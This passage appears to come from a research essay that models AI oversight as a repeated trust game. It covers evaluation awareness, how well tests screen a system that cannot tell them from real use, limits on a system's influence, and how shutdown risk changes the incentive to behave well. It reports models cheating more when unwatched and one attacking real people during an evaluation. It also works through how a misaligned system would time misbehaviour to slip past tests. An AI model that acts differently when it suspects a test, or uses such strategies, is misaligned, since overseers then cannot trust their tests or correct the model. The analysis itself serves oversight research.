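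cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates these questions. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, and evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in one. A fully aware model with perfect invariance would make every test informative. Anthropic's investigators looked for signs of awareness inside Mythos 5.2 while it went through automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected the model's internal treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36%. As cheema points out, the figures show neither whether awareness made conduct better or worse nor by how much.

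*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling a model that it is being tested changes how often it cheats. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

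If those rates were typical of a badly behaved model, a clean run would still be some evidence of good behaviour even after the warning. Each clean run would favour the hypothesis that the model never cheats by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.66 (about 1.5) without the warning and 1/0.93 (about 1.08) with it. To multiply the odds of that hypothesis by 100, overseers would need 12 clean runs without the warning or 64 with it. My illustration above is more pessimistic because it assumes that a strategic system never misbehaves in a test it recognises.

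Suspecting a test can also lead to worse conduct. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

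Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model thought nothing was at stake. This makes sense as long as a well-behaved system would be more careful before concluding that its targets are not real, because a misaligned system would then be more likely to behave badly in the test. When a system suspects a test, overseers can therefore still learn a good deal from a failure, though they may learn little from a pass.

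### Tests that look like real use

If a system wants to misbehave in real use but cannot tell tests from real tasks, it risks exposing itself in a test by misbehaving, or missing its only real opportunity by behaving well. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what an overseer can gain from this uncertainty. In their model, the overseer runs tests and then decides whether to deploy the system for one real task, which looks the same as the tests. An aligned system shares the overseer's goals. A misaligned one gains R if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the overseer never deploys it.

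These payoffs describe an especially hostile system, which would rather stay undeployed than be deployed and behave well. The AI system in the trust game, however, would rather be trusted and comply than be restricted. Chen and colleagues show that their overseer could get a system with that preference to behave well all the time.

They also assume that the system has no memory of earlier tests, as when a developer resets a model between runs or runs several copies in parallel. It therefore has to choose the same probability g of good conduct each time. Suppose the overseer runs N tests and deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned system's expected payoff is

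gᴺ × [(1 − g)R − g].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it then expects from deployment. The payoff is highest at

g = [N / (N + 1)] × [R / (R + 1)].

If R is 4, a misaligned system behaves well in each test with probability 40% when there is one test, 73% when there are ten, and 78% when there are fifty. Its chance of passing all the tests falls from 40% to 4% and then to about one in 190,000. It behaves well more often as tests are added, but never more than 80% of the time, because at that rate deployment would be worth nothing to it. With enough tests, it is therefore almost certain to fail at least one, which Chen and colleagues call screening.

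The possibility of a test also improves a misaligned system's conduct in real use, an effect called disciplining. Whether an overseer should rely on it depends on the stakes. The overseer in the trust game needs 90% good conduct before deployment is worthwhile, so it should screen out a system that will never behave well more than 80% of the time. If R were 19, the system's limit would be 95%. The overseer could then announce that it will deploy any system that behaves well in slightly under 95% of a very large number of tests. A misaligned system would behave well at about that rate, pass, and continue at the same rate in real use. With the trust game's payoffs, the overseer would gain about 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 from deploying it, compared with 0 from screening it out.

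This kind of disciplining requires the overseer to commit to its rule in advance. Otherwise, if deploying a misaligned system were clearly profitable, the overseer would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the system would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the overseer can do no better than screening, which means identifying misaligned systems and not deploying them. Screening still works because an overseer who has just seen a system fail has good reason to reject it anyway.

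A system with a good memory can face the same uncertainty if the overseer chooses the number of tests at random. If the overseer commits to the number drawn, this can work as well as erasing the system's memory. For example, if every number from zero to some large maximum is equally likely, a hostile system may do best to misbehave at the first opportunity, because any task might be the real one. But the overseer then has to be willing to deploy a system that has passed no tests.

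Chen and colleagues prove that without that commitment, tests are useless against a system that remembers them. At the last point where the overseer could deploy it, the system knows that no tests remain, so it misbehaves. An overseer who foresees this will deploy only if it was already confident enough before testing. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier point. So in their model, tests can help an overseer who cannot commit only if the system forgets them.

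It is a strong assumption that the system cannot tell tests from deployment at all, and Chen and colleagues partly relax it. They let the system see clues about whether it is in a test, and show that an overseer with enough tests and a binding rule can still screen almost perfectly, provided every clue appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A hostile system must misbehave after some clue, or it would only lose from being deployed. Since that clue also appears in tests, enough tests will eventually catch the system.

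So screening can still work on a model that correctly suspects 96% of its tests, if the other 4% look exactly like real use. The overseer may need about 25 times as many tests, as in the example with 1,000 clean tests. Screening fails if real use has a feature that tests never reproduce, such as a genuine payment or a live reply from a person outside the company. Better simulations help only if they leave no such clue.

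The model also ends after a single real task. A long deployment gives the system many chances to learn that it is no longer in a test, for example when its actions have effects that a simulation would not produce. A system that keeps notes between sessions may also violate the model's assumption about memory.

### Limiting what a system can influence

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study how much information an overseer should give an AI system, rather than how to find out which kind of system it is. In their example, a doctor uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat. The doctor knows from past data that treatment would help 40% of them, and gives the system one further attribute that also divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The system reports how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. Each correct treatment scores 1 and each mistaken one scores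 −1.

At best, the attribute identifies exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this truthfully, so the doctor gains an average of 0.4 per patient. At worst, the system reports that two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller group need treatment, when in fact everyone in the smaller group does and nobody in the larger group does. The doctor cannot detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60% equals the 40% of patients known to need treatment. The doctor then treats everyone in the larger group for nothing and leaves everyone in need untreated, for an average loss of 0.6 per patient. Without the system, the doctor would treat nobody and get 0.

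A misaligned system in this model always passes the doctor's check against past data. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not the system is aligned, and the doctor would learn nothing about the system's motives from a long series of passed checks. The doctor can still control how many patients the system affects. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1% of all patients, even the worst report leads to mistaken treatment for at most 1%. The benefit from an honest system shrinks to the same extent.

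Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach as complementary to that of Chen and colleagues. Tests can eventually let an overseer give an aligned system full freedom, but only if they resemble real use closely enough. Limits on information work even against a system that recognises every test. But an aligned system has to work under those limits too, and its record under them gives the overseer no reason to lift them.

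## How the risk of permanent shutdown changes the incentive to behave well

The 1989 theorem assumes that the game never ends. Luo instead assumes that the game continues after each period with some probability, called the survival probability, which can depend on what both sides did in that period. Overseers might be more likely to shut down an AI system that has just exploited their trust than one that has complied. They might also be more likely to shut down a restricted system than a trusted one, since a restricted system does little for them.

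Most of the other assumptions are unchanged, including exact monitoring and short-run overseers. Luo allows only one commitment type, which in the trust game is the system that always complies.

### What the future is worth when it can end

From here on, s stands for the survival probability. A system that survives a period receives that period's payoff, v. A system that overseers shut down gets nothing for that period or any later one. Luo applies no other discounting, so the system is as patient as it could be, and later payoffs count for less only because it may not be there to collect them. If both sides repeat the same actions for ever, the total is worth

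sv + s²v + s³v + … = sv / (1 − s).

The system survives an average of s/(1 − s) periods. At s = 0.99 that is 99 periods, so a payoff of 2 per period is worth 198 in total. Payoffs in the earlier sections were averages per period, but Luo uses totals here because the game is sure to end. A very patient player's average over an infinite future would therefore be close to zero whether the game had gone well or badly.

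If the probability s that the system survives each period does not depend on what either side does, it works exactly like a discount factor. Permanent restriction after a first offence then deters exploitation only if s is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for the discount factor δ in the game without exit. But assuming a more patient system raises δ without reducing the risk of shutdown. In the standard model, a very patient system gives almost no weight to what it could gain by exploiting today. But if it has a 60% chance of being shut down each period, the current period makes up 60% of the value of a steady stream of payoffs, even if the system is perfectly patient.

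### Less time to become believed

Permanent shutdown also limits how long a system has to convince its overseers. In the counting argument behind the 1989 theorem, a system that starts with a reputation of 1% and always complies faces at most 43 restricted periods. A patient system can wait these out if it is sure to survive them. If each restricted period carries a 1% risk of shutdown, the system's chance of surviving all 43 is 65%. That chance falls to 11% at a 5% risk and to 1% at a 10% risk. These risks include shutdown by false alarm, which a system faces even if it never exploits.

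| Risk of shutdown in each restricted period | Survives 9 periods | Survives 43 periods | Survives 458 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| 1% | 91% | 65% | 1% |
| 5% | 63% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 39% | 1% | almost 0 |

The 43 periods are a worst case. Overseers who expect a strategic system to comply half the time need only nine periods, which the system has a fair chance of surviving even at a 10% risk per period. The last column shows the worst case for overseers who need to be 99% sure before they trust a system. These overseers are likely to be in charge of the most dangerous systems, and I expect them to be quick to shut a system down too. Under them, even a 1% risk per period leaves a committed system almost no chance of surviving the longest possible wait.

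### The incentive condition

Luo's answer to the first problem, the shrunken future, is a condition on the system's incentives. Two values go into it. The Stackelberg value, S, is what the system gets in total if it always complies and overseers always trust it. The one-shot value, N, is what it gets if it always exploits and they always restrict it, which is the equilibrium of a single round repeated until shutdown. With the trust game's payoffs,

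S = 2s / (1 − s), using the survival probability of a trusted system that complies, and

N = s / (1 − s), using the survival probability of a restricted system that exploits.

Suppose that complying today secures S from tomorrow on, and that exploiting today leaves only N. If overseers trust the system today, it prefers to comply when

(survival if it complies) × (2 + S) > (survival if it exploits) × (3 + N).

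If they restrict it today, the current payoffs are 0 and 1 instead of 2 and 3, so it prefers to comply when

(survival if it complies) × S > (survival if it exploits) × (1 + N).

Luo's condition requires compliance to be the system's better choice against every response that would be sensible for overseers at some expected rate of compliance. In the trust game, overseers can trust the system, restrict it or, if they expect exactly 90% compliance, choose between the two at random. Both inequalities must therefore hold, and if they do, compliance is also the better choice against any random mixture of the two responses.

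The second inequality is needed even though a system that always complies should never be restricted. Overseers who expect exploitation will restrict the system, and if it has no reason to comply under restriction, their expectation will come true.

### Three cases

The survival probabilities in the next table are made up for illustration and do not come from Luo. The last two columns compare the value of complying with the value of exploiting.

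| Case | Trusted, complies | Trusted, exploits | Restricted, complies | Restricted, exploits | If trusted: comply or exploit | If restricted: comply or exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 198 or 2.8 | 178 or 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.33 or 1.37 | 0.40 or 0.43 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.33 or 0.98 | 0.40 or 0.25 |

In case A, a trusted system has a 1% chance of being shut down at once if it complies and a 30% chance if it exploits. Complying is worth 0.99 × (2 + 198) = 198 and exploiting is worth 0.7 × (3 + 1) = 2.8, so the condition holds by a wide margin.

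Case B could describe a developer that replaces its models quickly whatever they do. The system's conduct has no effect on its survival, so the survival probability multiplies both sides of each inequality and cancels out. The system then behaves well only if S − N, the value of future trust, exceeds 1, the immediate gain from exploiting. Here S − N is only 0.90, so the system exploits. Luo finds a condition of the same form for a government whose survival depends only on how many people join a revolt. The government punishes rebels only if the value of a reputation for doing so exceeds the loss from punishing them.

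The system is worse off in case C than in case B, because its chance of surviving after exploitation is ten percentage points lower, whether it is trusted or restricted, and its other survival probabilities are unchanged. Yet compliance becomes its better choice, because only misconduct carries the extra risk. Much smaller cuts to the case B probabilities would have the same effect. It is enough to lower the chance of survival after exploitation from 40% to 39% when the system is trusted, and from 30% to 28% when it is restricted.

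A developer could also fix case B without punishing anything, by raising trusted systems' survival rate from 40% to 42% regardless of their conduct. S − N would then rise to 1.02, making compliance worthwhile. Shutdown therefore strengthens the incentive to behave well when it depends on conduct, but weakens it when it comes early regardless of conduct. A policy can have both effects at once. In Luo's version of the chain-store game, for any given chance that the shop survives a fight, the condition holds if and only if its chance of surviving after sharing the market is low enough.

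*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm that invests in quality and decides when to leave the market. If the firm is as unsure of its product's quality as its customers are, it stops investing as its reputation nears the point of exit, because it has so little time left to benefit. If the firm knows its product's quality, it keeps investing, because a success could still avert the exit.

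False alarms weaken the incentive to behave well by shortening the life of a system that does. In case A, a trusted system that complies has a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Raising that risk to 5% cuts S from 198 to 38, and raising it to 20% cuts S to 8. Even 8 is well above the 2.8 from exploiting, so an overseer in case A can shut systems down on fairly poor evidence without removing their incentive to behave well. However, at a 20% risk, a compliant system lasts four periods on average instead of 99.

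The result in case C depends on Luo's assumption that a system shut down during a period also loses that period's payoff. An AI agent that copies data or moves money might finish before anyone intervenes. If the system keeps the current payoff even when overseers shut it down, complying under trust in case C is worth 3.33 and exploiting is worth 3.38, so the condition fails. In case A, complying is worth 200 and exploiting 4.4, so the condition still holds. A shutdown that comes too late to undo the gain can still deter exploitation, but only if the system has a longer future to lose.

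### When everyone knows the system is strategic

Luo first works out what is possible without reputation, when everyone knows the system is strategic. Proposition 1 states that every total between N and S is possible in equilibrium if and only if compliance is at least as good as exploitation while overseers trust the system. In case A, the total can be any value from 1 to 198.

The proof uses the harshest threat, permanent restriction after one offence, so the system compares S with what it would get by exploiting once and then receiving N. If complying is worth more, S is an equilibrium value. Permanent distrust is always an equilibrium too, and a public coin toss at the start to choose between the two equilibria gives any value in between. If exploiting is worth more, no equilibrium can sustain compliance, because none offers more than S as a reward or less than N as a punishment. In case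 B, exploiting is worth more both in this comparison and when the system is restricted, so a system known to be strategic exploits in every period and gets 0.43.

The threat in that proof depends on overseers remembering an offence and treating the system differently afterwards, even though they have learned nothing new about its type. A Markov equilibrium rules this out because behaviour can depend on the past only through the system's current reputation. If the system is known to be strategic, its reputation stays at zero. By Proposition 2, it then exploits in every period and gets only N. Luo argues that if future behaviour cannot respond to what the system does today, the system has no reason to do anything except maximise its payoff in the current period.

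That step has a gap. Today's conduct cannot change how overseers will treat the system, but it can still change whether the system is there to be treated at all. Take case A, and suppose that overseers always trust a system they know to be strategic and that it always complies. Complying is worth 198. If it exploited once and they went on trusting it, it would get

0.7 × (3 + 198) = 140.7.

The risk of shutdown alone is enough to keep the system compliant. Overseers who expect compliance are right to trust it, and neither side's behaviour depends on the past, so this is a Markov equilibrium. Its value is 198, compared with a maximum of 1 under Proposition 2. Permanent distrust is also a Markov equilibrium of the same game, so without reputation the outcome again depends on what overseers expect.

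Proposition 2 holds when survival depends only on how overseers respond and not on the system's own conduct, as in case B and in Luo's model of revolts. The gap is in the March 2026 version of the proof. Luo still states the main result for "the unique Markov equilibrium" in the abstract of the September 2026 draft.

### A reputation the system keeps without having to build it

The main result, Theorem 1, applies when overseers give any positive probability to the type that always complies and the incentive condition holds. In every Markov equilibrium, a strategic system then complies in every period, overseers trust it from the first period, and its value is S.

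Luo proves this by ruling out everything else a strategic system with a clean record might do. If the system exploited even once, it would reveal its type, and by Proposition 2 it would get N from then on.

If a strategic system planned to exploit for certain in some period, overseers would take compliance in that period as proof that they were facing the commitment type, and would trust the system from then on. The system could then get S by complying once. Under the incentive condition, this is better than exploiting, even if overseers restrict the system in that period, so it would drop the plan.

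The system could also choose at random, but only if complying and exploiting were worth exactly the same to it. If there is a last period in which it randomises, complying in that period leads to certain trust afterwards and so to S, and the condition makes compliance strictly better. If there is no last such period, its reputation rises towards 100% as its record stays clean. Overseers eventually trust it in every period, so compliance again leads to almost S. Either way, the two actions are not worth the same, so certain compliance is the only option left.

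Since both types comply, overseers learn nothing from the first period, and the system's reputation does not change. In a Markov equilibrium, the overseers' behaviour depends only on that reputation, so it does not change either. They trust the system at the start and continue to trust it. This solves the second problem, the lack of time, because there are no restricted periods, let alone 43, for the system to survive. The system keeps its initial reputation, whether that is 10% or one in a million, and would lose all of it by exploiting once.

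The older proof guarantees much less. In case A, suppose the system starts with a reputation of 1% and always complies, but overseers restrict it for 43 periods before trusting it. Its chance of surviving those periods is 0.9⁴³, or about 1%, which reduces its guaranteed value from 198 to about 2.1. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumption that overseers' behaviour depends on the past only through the system's reputation. Luo shows that without this assumption, reputation is worth almost nothing in some equilibria, even though the incentive condition holds.

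Luo explains the role of the Markov assumption by separating two questions that overseers ask in any reputation model: whether the system has acted like the commitment type, and whether it will continue to. A long clean record normally settles both. When the game may end early, the record may never get long enough to settle the second. The Markov assumption then takes the record's place by tying overseers' actions directly to their beliefs about the system's type.

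### What is left of the theorem after the correction

The proof of Theorem 1 uses Proposition 2 to establish what happens after an offence, so the gap affects this proof too. If overseers might forgive a system they know to be strategic, the system could get more than N after exploiting. The incentive condition then has to weigh compliance against exploitation followed by the best value the system could still get.

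Case A passes this stricter test. Even if overseers forgave the system completely, exploiting would be worth 141 when it is trusted and 0.5 × (1 + 198) = 99.5 when it is restricted, while complying would be worth 198 and 178. The steps of Luo's proof therefore still hold. Overseers' doubt about the system's type also still matters in case A, because permanent distrust is a Markov equilibrium when they know the system is strategic, and any positive reputation eliminates that equilibrium.

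Case C does not pass. With full forgiveness, a restricted system gets 0.2 × (1 + 1.33) = 0.47 by exploiting and 0.40 by complying. This allows a second Markov equilibrium if the initial reputation is below 90%. Overseers begin by restricting the system because they expect a strategic type to exploit, and it does. If it survives, which happens one time in five, overseers know it is strategic but trust it anyway. It complies from then on because the higher risk of shutdown makes exploiting worth slightly less than complying (1.30 against 1.33). The strategic type's total value in this equilibrium is 0.47 instead of 1.33.

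In case C, then, Theorem 1 also requires the assumption that overseers keep restricting a system after it has exploited their trust. Most overseers probably would, but the assumption is about how they treat a system whose type they already know, and neither the incentive condition nor the Markov assumption guarantees it.

### What overseers learn when compliance pays

In the equilibrium where the system always complies, its clean record is rewarded but doesn't show which of the two types it is, because both types behave the same way. Overseers trust the system because they understand its incentives, and those incentives depend on its chances of avoiding permanent shutdown staying as they are.

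Suppose a developer runs a system under the conditions of case A, then announces that it will soon retire the model however the model behaves, so the survival probabilities fall to those of case B. The announcement changes neither the system's clean record nor its reputation, but a strategic system now does better by exploiting, so an overseer who relied on the record would be making a mistake. At a 10% reputation, the overseer should expect compliance with probability 10% and restrict the system at once.

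In case B, a record reveals character quickly. A strategic system exploits from the first period, so a single act of compliance raises a system's reputation from 10% to 100%. But a committed system under restriction has only a 30% chance of surviving that period, so its overseers will usually shut it down before they can use what they have learned.

### When the condition fails only under restriction

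Luo also proves a converse to Theorem 1. It applies to games in which restriction always lowers the system's survival and never raises its payoff, and in which overseers restrict less when they expect more compliance. If the incentive condition clearly fails in such a game, at least one Markov equilibrium gives the system less than S when its initial reputation is small.

A small change to case B shows how this can happen. Suppose overseers shut down trusted systems slightly more often for exploiting, so that their survival rate after exploitation falls from 40% to 35%. A restricted system still survives 30% of the time whatever it does. Compliance is now better than exploitation for a trusted system, by 1.33 to 1.20, but still worse for a restricted one, by 0.40 to 0.43.

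With an initial reputation of 10%, the game has a Markov equilibrium in which the system always complies and overseers always trust it. In another, overseers restrict the system and a strategic type exploits until they shut it down. It could prove itself trustworthy by complying once, but it would have only a 30% chance of still being in operation to benefit. Luo's proof also uses intermediate equilibria where the system randomises in the first period. In this example, overseers in such an equilibrium would trust the system about 18% of the time at first, and the system's value would be 0.56.

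In this example, overseers penalise exploitation only once they have granted trust. A developer that tests models in a sandbox and discards most of them for reasons unrelated to their conduct there would be in much the same position. To rule out the distrustful equilibrium, the developer would have to let conduct under restriction affect survival too. With the figures above, cutting a restricted system's chance of survival from 30% to 28% when it exploits is enough, provided overseers do not later forgive it.

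## How reputation can become worthless even for a well-placed system

Luo proves in Proposition 3 that a system can end up with almost nothing even if it meets the full incentive condition, under restriction as well as under trust. For any payoffs that would let the long-run player earn something by committing to a suitable action, there are survival probabilities that make the Stackelberg value as large as one likes. One equilibrium achieves that value, but another gives the long-run player almost nothing. The initial reputation must be low for this to happen, because overseers who were nearly sure they faced the commitment type would trust the system anyway.

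### One fatal period of distrust

The trust game can show how this happens. Suppose the survival probabilities are as follows (again, invented for illustration):

| | System complies | System exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer trusts | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Overseer restricts | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Overseers shut down a restricted system 99% of the time whatever it does, perhaps because it costs money to run and is useless to them. The Stackelberg value S is 198, as in case A, and the one-shot value N is about 0.01.

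The incentive condition holds easily. A trusted system gets 198 from complying and 0.7 × (3 + 0.01) = 2.1 from exploiting. A restricted system gets 0.01 × 198 = 1.98 from complying and 0.01 × (1 + 0.01) = 0.01 from exploiting. In one equilibrium, overseers trust the system from the start, it always complies, and its value is 198.

Now suppose the initial reputation is 10% and everyone expects something else. The first overseer restricts the system, and a strategic system exploits. If it survives, every later overseer trusts it and it complies from then on, whatever it did in the first period. Nobody gains by departing from this plan:

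- The first overseer expects only the commitment type to comply, which gives a 10% chance of compliance. Trust requires 90%, so restricting is right.
- In the first period, the system's conduct affects neither its chance of survival nor its later treatment. Exploiting is worth 0.01 × (1 + 198) = 1.99 and complying is worth 0.01 × (0 + 198) = 1.98, so it exploits.
- Later overseers know that a system that exploited is strategic, but they expect it to comply from now on, so trusting it is right.
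- A trusted system gets 198 by complying and, as in case A, only 140.7 by exploiting once, even if overseers forgive it.

The system's value is therefore 1.99 instead of 198. Its conduct in the first period fully reveals its type, but good conduct brings it no more benefit than bad conduct would.

The distrust also lasts only one period, while the counting argument behind the 1989 theorem allows up to 21 restricted periods at this initial reputation. A patient system that was sure to survive would lose very little from it. When exit is possible, that one period ends 99 games in 100, including those in which the system is the commitment type and complies.

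The overseers lose out as well. If they trusted the system from the start, about a hundred successive overseers would each gain 1. In the distrustful equilibrium, only one does on average. The first overseer has no reason to prevent this, because it cares only about its own period.

More extreme survival probabilities widen the gap between S and the system's value in the distrustful equilibrium. If a restricted system survives only 0.1% of the time, its distrustful value falls to 0.2, while S stays at 198. If a trusted, compliant system survives 99.9% of the time, S rises to 1,998, and the distrustful value still approaches zero as the survival rate under restriction approaches zero.

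### Why later overseers might forgive

In this example, overseers can trust even a system they have just caught exploiting, because the risk of shutdown alone keeps a trusted system compliant. Every overseer after the first can ignore the system's record.

Suppose exploiting overseers' trust carried no extra risk of shutdown, so that a trusted system survived 99% of the time whatever it did. Forgiveness would then need to be backed by a threat. Overseers could overlook an offence in the first period but permanently restrict the system after any later one. The threat would work, because complying would be worth 198 and exploiting 0.99 × (3 + 0.01) = 2.98. The first-period comparison would still be 1.99 against 1.98.

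Forgiveness also depends on the game having no known last period. In Dilmé and Kolb's chain-store game, which has one, a shop that has lost its reputation faces a new competitor in every remaining period and never fights. If the trust game had a known last period, a trusted system would exploit in it, because exploiting would be worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, compared with 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for not exploiting. Overseers would therefore restrict the system in that period, which would leave it almost nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier period back to the start.

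Luo presents the Markov assumption as excluding equilibria of this kind. That is right when the overseers rely on a threat, because they then treat a system that offended once differently from one that offended again, although both have a reputation of zero. The Markov assumption forbids this difference in treatment, and 198 is then the only possible value.

That claim is wrong for the survival probabilities in the table, where the distrustful equilibrium is also a Markov equilibrium under Luo's definition. Overseers restrict the system at a reputation of 10% and trust it at 0% and at 100%, so their behaviour depends only on its current reputation. This is possible because of the gap in Proposition 2 that also affected case C. When conduct affects survival, Markov overseers can trust a system they know to be strategic. Conduct also affects survival in Luo's own proof of Proposition 3, where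 a trusted player who misbehaves almost certainly exits.

Luo's argument for certain compliance works if we also assume that a better reputation never makes overseers trust the system less. The distrustful equilibrium violates this assumption, because overseers there trust the system more once they know that it is not the commitment type. Under the assumption, if overseers fully trust a system with no reputation, they must also trust one with a reputation of 10%, and the value is 198 from the start. If they do not fully trust a system with no reputation, a system that has revealed its type gets about 0.5 at most in a Markov equilibrium. Exploiting is then far worse than complying, as Luo's argument requires.

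### How little it takes to break the equilibrium

The system exploits in the first period because exploiting yields 1.99 and complying yields 1.98. It would comply instead if complying under restriction raised its chance of survival by more than a factor of 199/198, or about half a percent. That means a rise from 1% to just over 1.005%, or about one extra survivor in every 20,000 restricted systems. The required factor is 1 + 1/S, so the more valuable trust is, the smaller the improvement needed to break the equilibrium.

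Imperfect forgiveness has the same effect. If there were a 1% chance that later overseers would never forgive the system's first offence, exploiting would be worth about 0.01 × (1 + 196) = 1.97, and the system would comply.

Luo allows that assumptions about survival stronger than the incentive condition might restore the value of reputation. The half-percent advantage is such an assumption, and it rules out every distrustful equilibrium of this game, including those that are not Markov. By the counting argument, overseers can doubt a system with a clean record enough to restrict it in only a limited number of periods. Examining the last of these periods shows why no distrustful equilibrium is possible.

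Suppose there is a last period of distrust. If the system complies in that period and survives, it gains permanent trust, worth 198. If it exploits, its future is worth at most 198, even with complete forgiveness. When overseers restrict it, it compares 198 times its chance of surviving after compliance with at most 199 times its chance of surviving after exploitation. It complies for certain if its chance of surviving is more than half a percent higher after compliance. It also complies if overseers trust it, since 198 is more than 140.7. But an overseer who foresees certain compliance has no reason to restrict the system, so this cannot be a period of distrust. If the number of such periods is limited and there is no last one, there are none.

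Case A passes this test easily, at 178 against 99.5 under restriction. Its value is therefore 198 in every equilibrium, and the improvement on the older guarantee of 2.1 does not depend on the Markov assumption.

So Proposition 3 describes a real danger only where conduct under restriction has almost no effect on survival, or where exploiting improves the odds of survival. An overseer who reads the sandbox logs before deciding which systems to keep would probably give compliance the small advantage it needs. An overseer who keeps the systems with the highest test scores might favor exploiting instead, if cheating raises the score. Suppose a restricted system survives 2% of the time when it exploits and 1% when it complies. Exploiting is then worth 3.98 and complying 1.98, so the distrustful equilibrium has a much wider margin. Luo's incentive condition still holds, because it assumes an exploiting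 system will get only N afterwards.

### A shop that exits when it shares the market

In Proposition 4, Luo applies both results to an endless version of the chain-store game. The shop gets 2 if the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters, the shop gets 1 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting, while the competitor gains 1 if the shop shares and loses 1 if it fights. The shop is likely to survive if the competitor stays out. Otherwise, its chance of survival depends on whether it shares or fights.

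According to the proposition, if the shop's chance of surviving after sharing is low enough, it gets its Stackelberg value in the only Markov equilibrium. But in other equilibria, it may get only the lowest payoff its rivals could hold it to. The equilibrium that supports this low payoff follows the one in Proposition 3. The first competitor enters, the shop shares, and if the shop survives, all later competitors stay out whatever it did.

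In the Markov half of the proof, Luo lets the shop's choice affect its survival, but in the other half, as written in the October 2025 draft, he treats the chance of exit as "sunk" by the time the shop moves, so fighting cannot help it survive. Only the immediate payoff then matters, so the shop shares.

The result changes if fighting affects survival. Suppose the shop survives 99% of the time when the competitor stays out, 50% when it fights and 1% when it shares. Permanent deterrence is worth 198. Even if sharing would not encourage any later competitors to enter, fighting the first is worth 0.5 × 198 = 99, while sharing is worth 0.01 × 199 = 1.99. The shop therefore fights, and a competitor who foresees this stays out, so the supposed equilibrium fails. The proof reduces the shop's value to nothing by making sharing increasingly dangerous, which also gives the shop more reason to fight.

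The argument about the last period of distrust applies here too. By Kreps and Wilson's counting argument, the shop can face only a limited number of entries if it always fights. It would be certain to fight the last of them, so no competitor enters at all. With these numbers, the shop gets 198 in every equilibrium, Markov or not.

Both halves of Proposition 4 can hold in a single game if the shop's survival depends only on whether a rival enters. But that assumption removes one of Luo's reasons for adding exit to this game, which is that fighting may help a shop keep its position after a rival enters. Luo has since listed a draft dated September 2026, whose abstract repeats the claim about the chain-store game word for word.

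### Governments that survive or fall at a threshold

In Luo's other application, the long-run player is a government facing repeated revolts. It decides how harshly to punish rebels only after it has survived, so the outcome of the revolt is settled before it moves. Punishing them is against the government's immediate interest, but a reputation for it may deter the next revolt.

The government's strength, θ, is the largest fraction of the population whose revolt it can withstand. θ varies a little from period to period around a fixed average. Each potential rebel sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. A rebel gains 1 if the revolt succeeds and loses c, the punishment, if it fails. Anyone who stays home gets 0.

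When the estimates are nearly exact, someone on the borderline between joining and staying at home considers every level of turnout about equally likely. The revolt then succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and joining is worth

(1 − θ) × 1 − θ × c.

This is zero when θ = 1/(1 + c). A punishment of 1 therefore deters revolts against governments stronger than 1/2, and a punishment of 3 deters revolts against governments stronger than 1/4.

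By Theorem 2, the outcome depends on whether the government's average strength is above this threshold, at the level of punishment it would most like to commit to. If it is above, then in the only Markov equilibrium the government punishes rebels, gets its Stackelberg value and is very likely to survive each period. If it is below, the government does not punish and almost certainly falls in the first period. If the threshold is 1/2, governments with average strengths of 0.52 and 0.48 could have completely different histories. Luo suggests this could explain why governments that look alike differ so much in how they punish and how long they last. The result holds in the limit where both the variation in strength and the errors in the estimates are very small.

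Outside Markov equilibria, even a strong government could fall. If rebels expect no punishment in the first period, nearly everyone revolts. A strategic government that happened to survive would not punish anyone, provided that later rebels would fear it equally whether or not it did. Punishment comes too late to affect its survival, so no survival advantage can break the distrustful equilibrium in this case.

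### Whether equal reputations should mean equal treatment

Without the Markov assumption, the theorist has to explain why overseers would treat the same reputation differently at different times, since two short-run overseers who expect the same conduct have the same reason to trust or restrict the system. Luo argues that the assumption excludes equilibria in which overseers vary their behaviour for reasons unrelated to anyone's payoffs, and calls some of these equilibria "potentially pathological". A pattern in which the first overseer restricts the system and later ones forgive it does seem contrived, unless something led them all to expect it.

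However, overseers who agree about a system's type can still expect different conduct from it. Two overseers may both give a system a 10% chance of being the commitment type but disagree about what a strategic system would do now, perhaps because similar systems behaved well after a similar warning in one overseer's experience but not in the other's. The Markov assumption rules out such differences.

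Luo cites earlier work that offers deeper reasons for the assumption. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) shows that if only one player moves at a time and all players but one have limited memory, only Markov equilibria survive when each player's payoffs include small random shocks that only that player sees.

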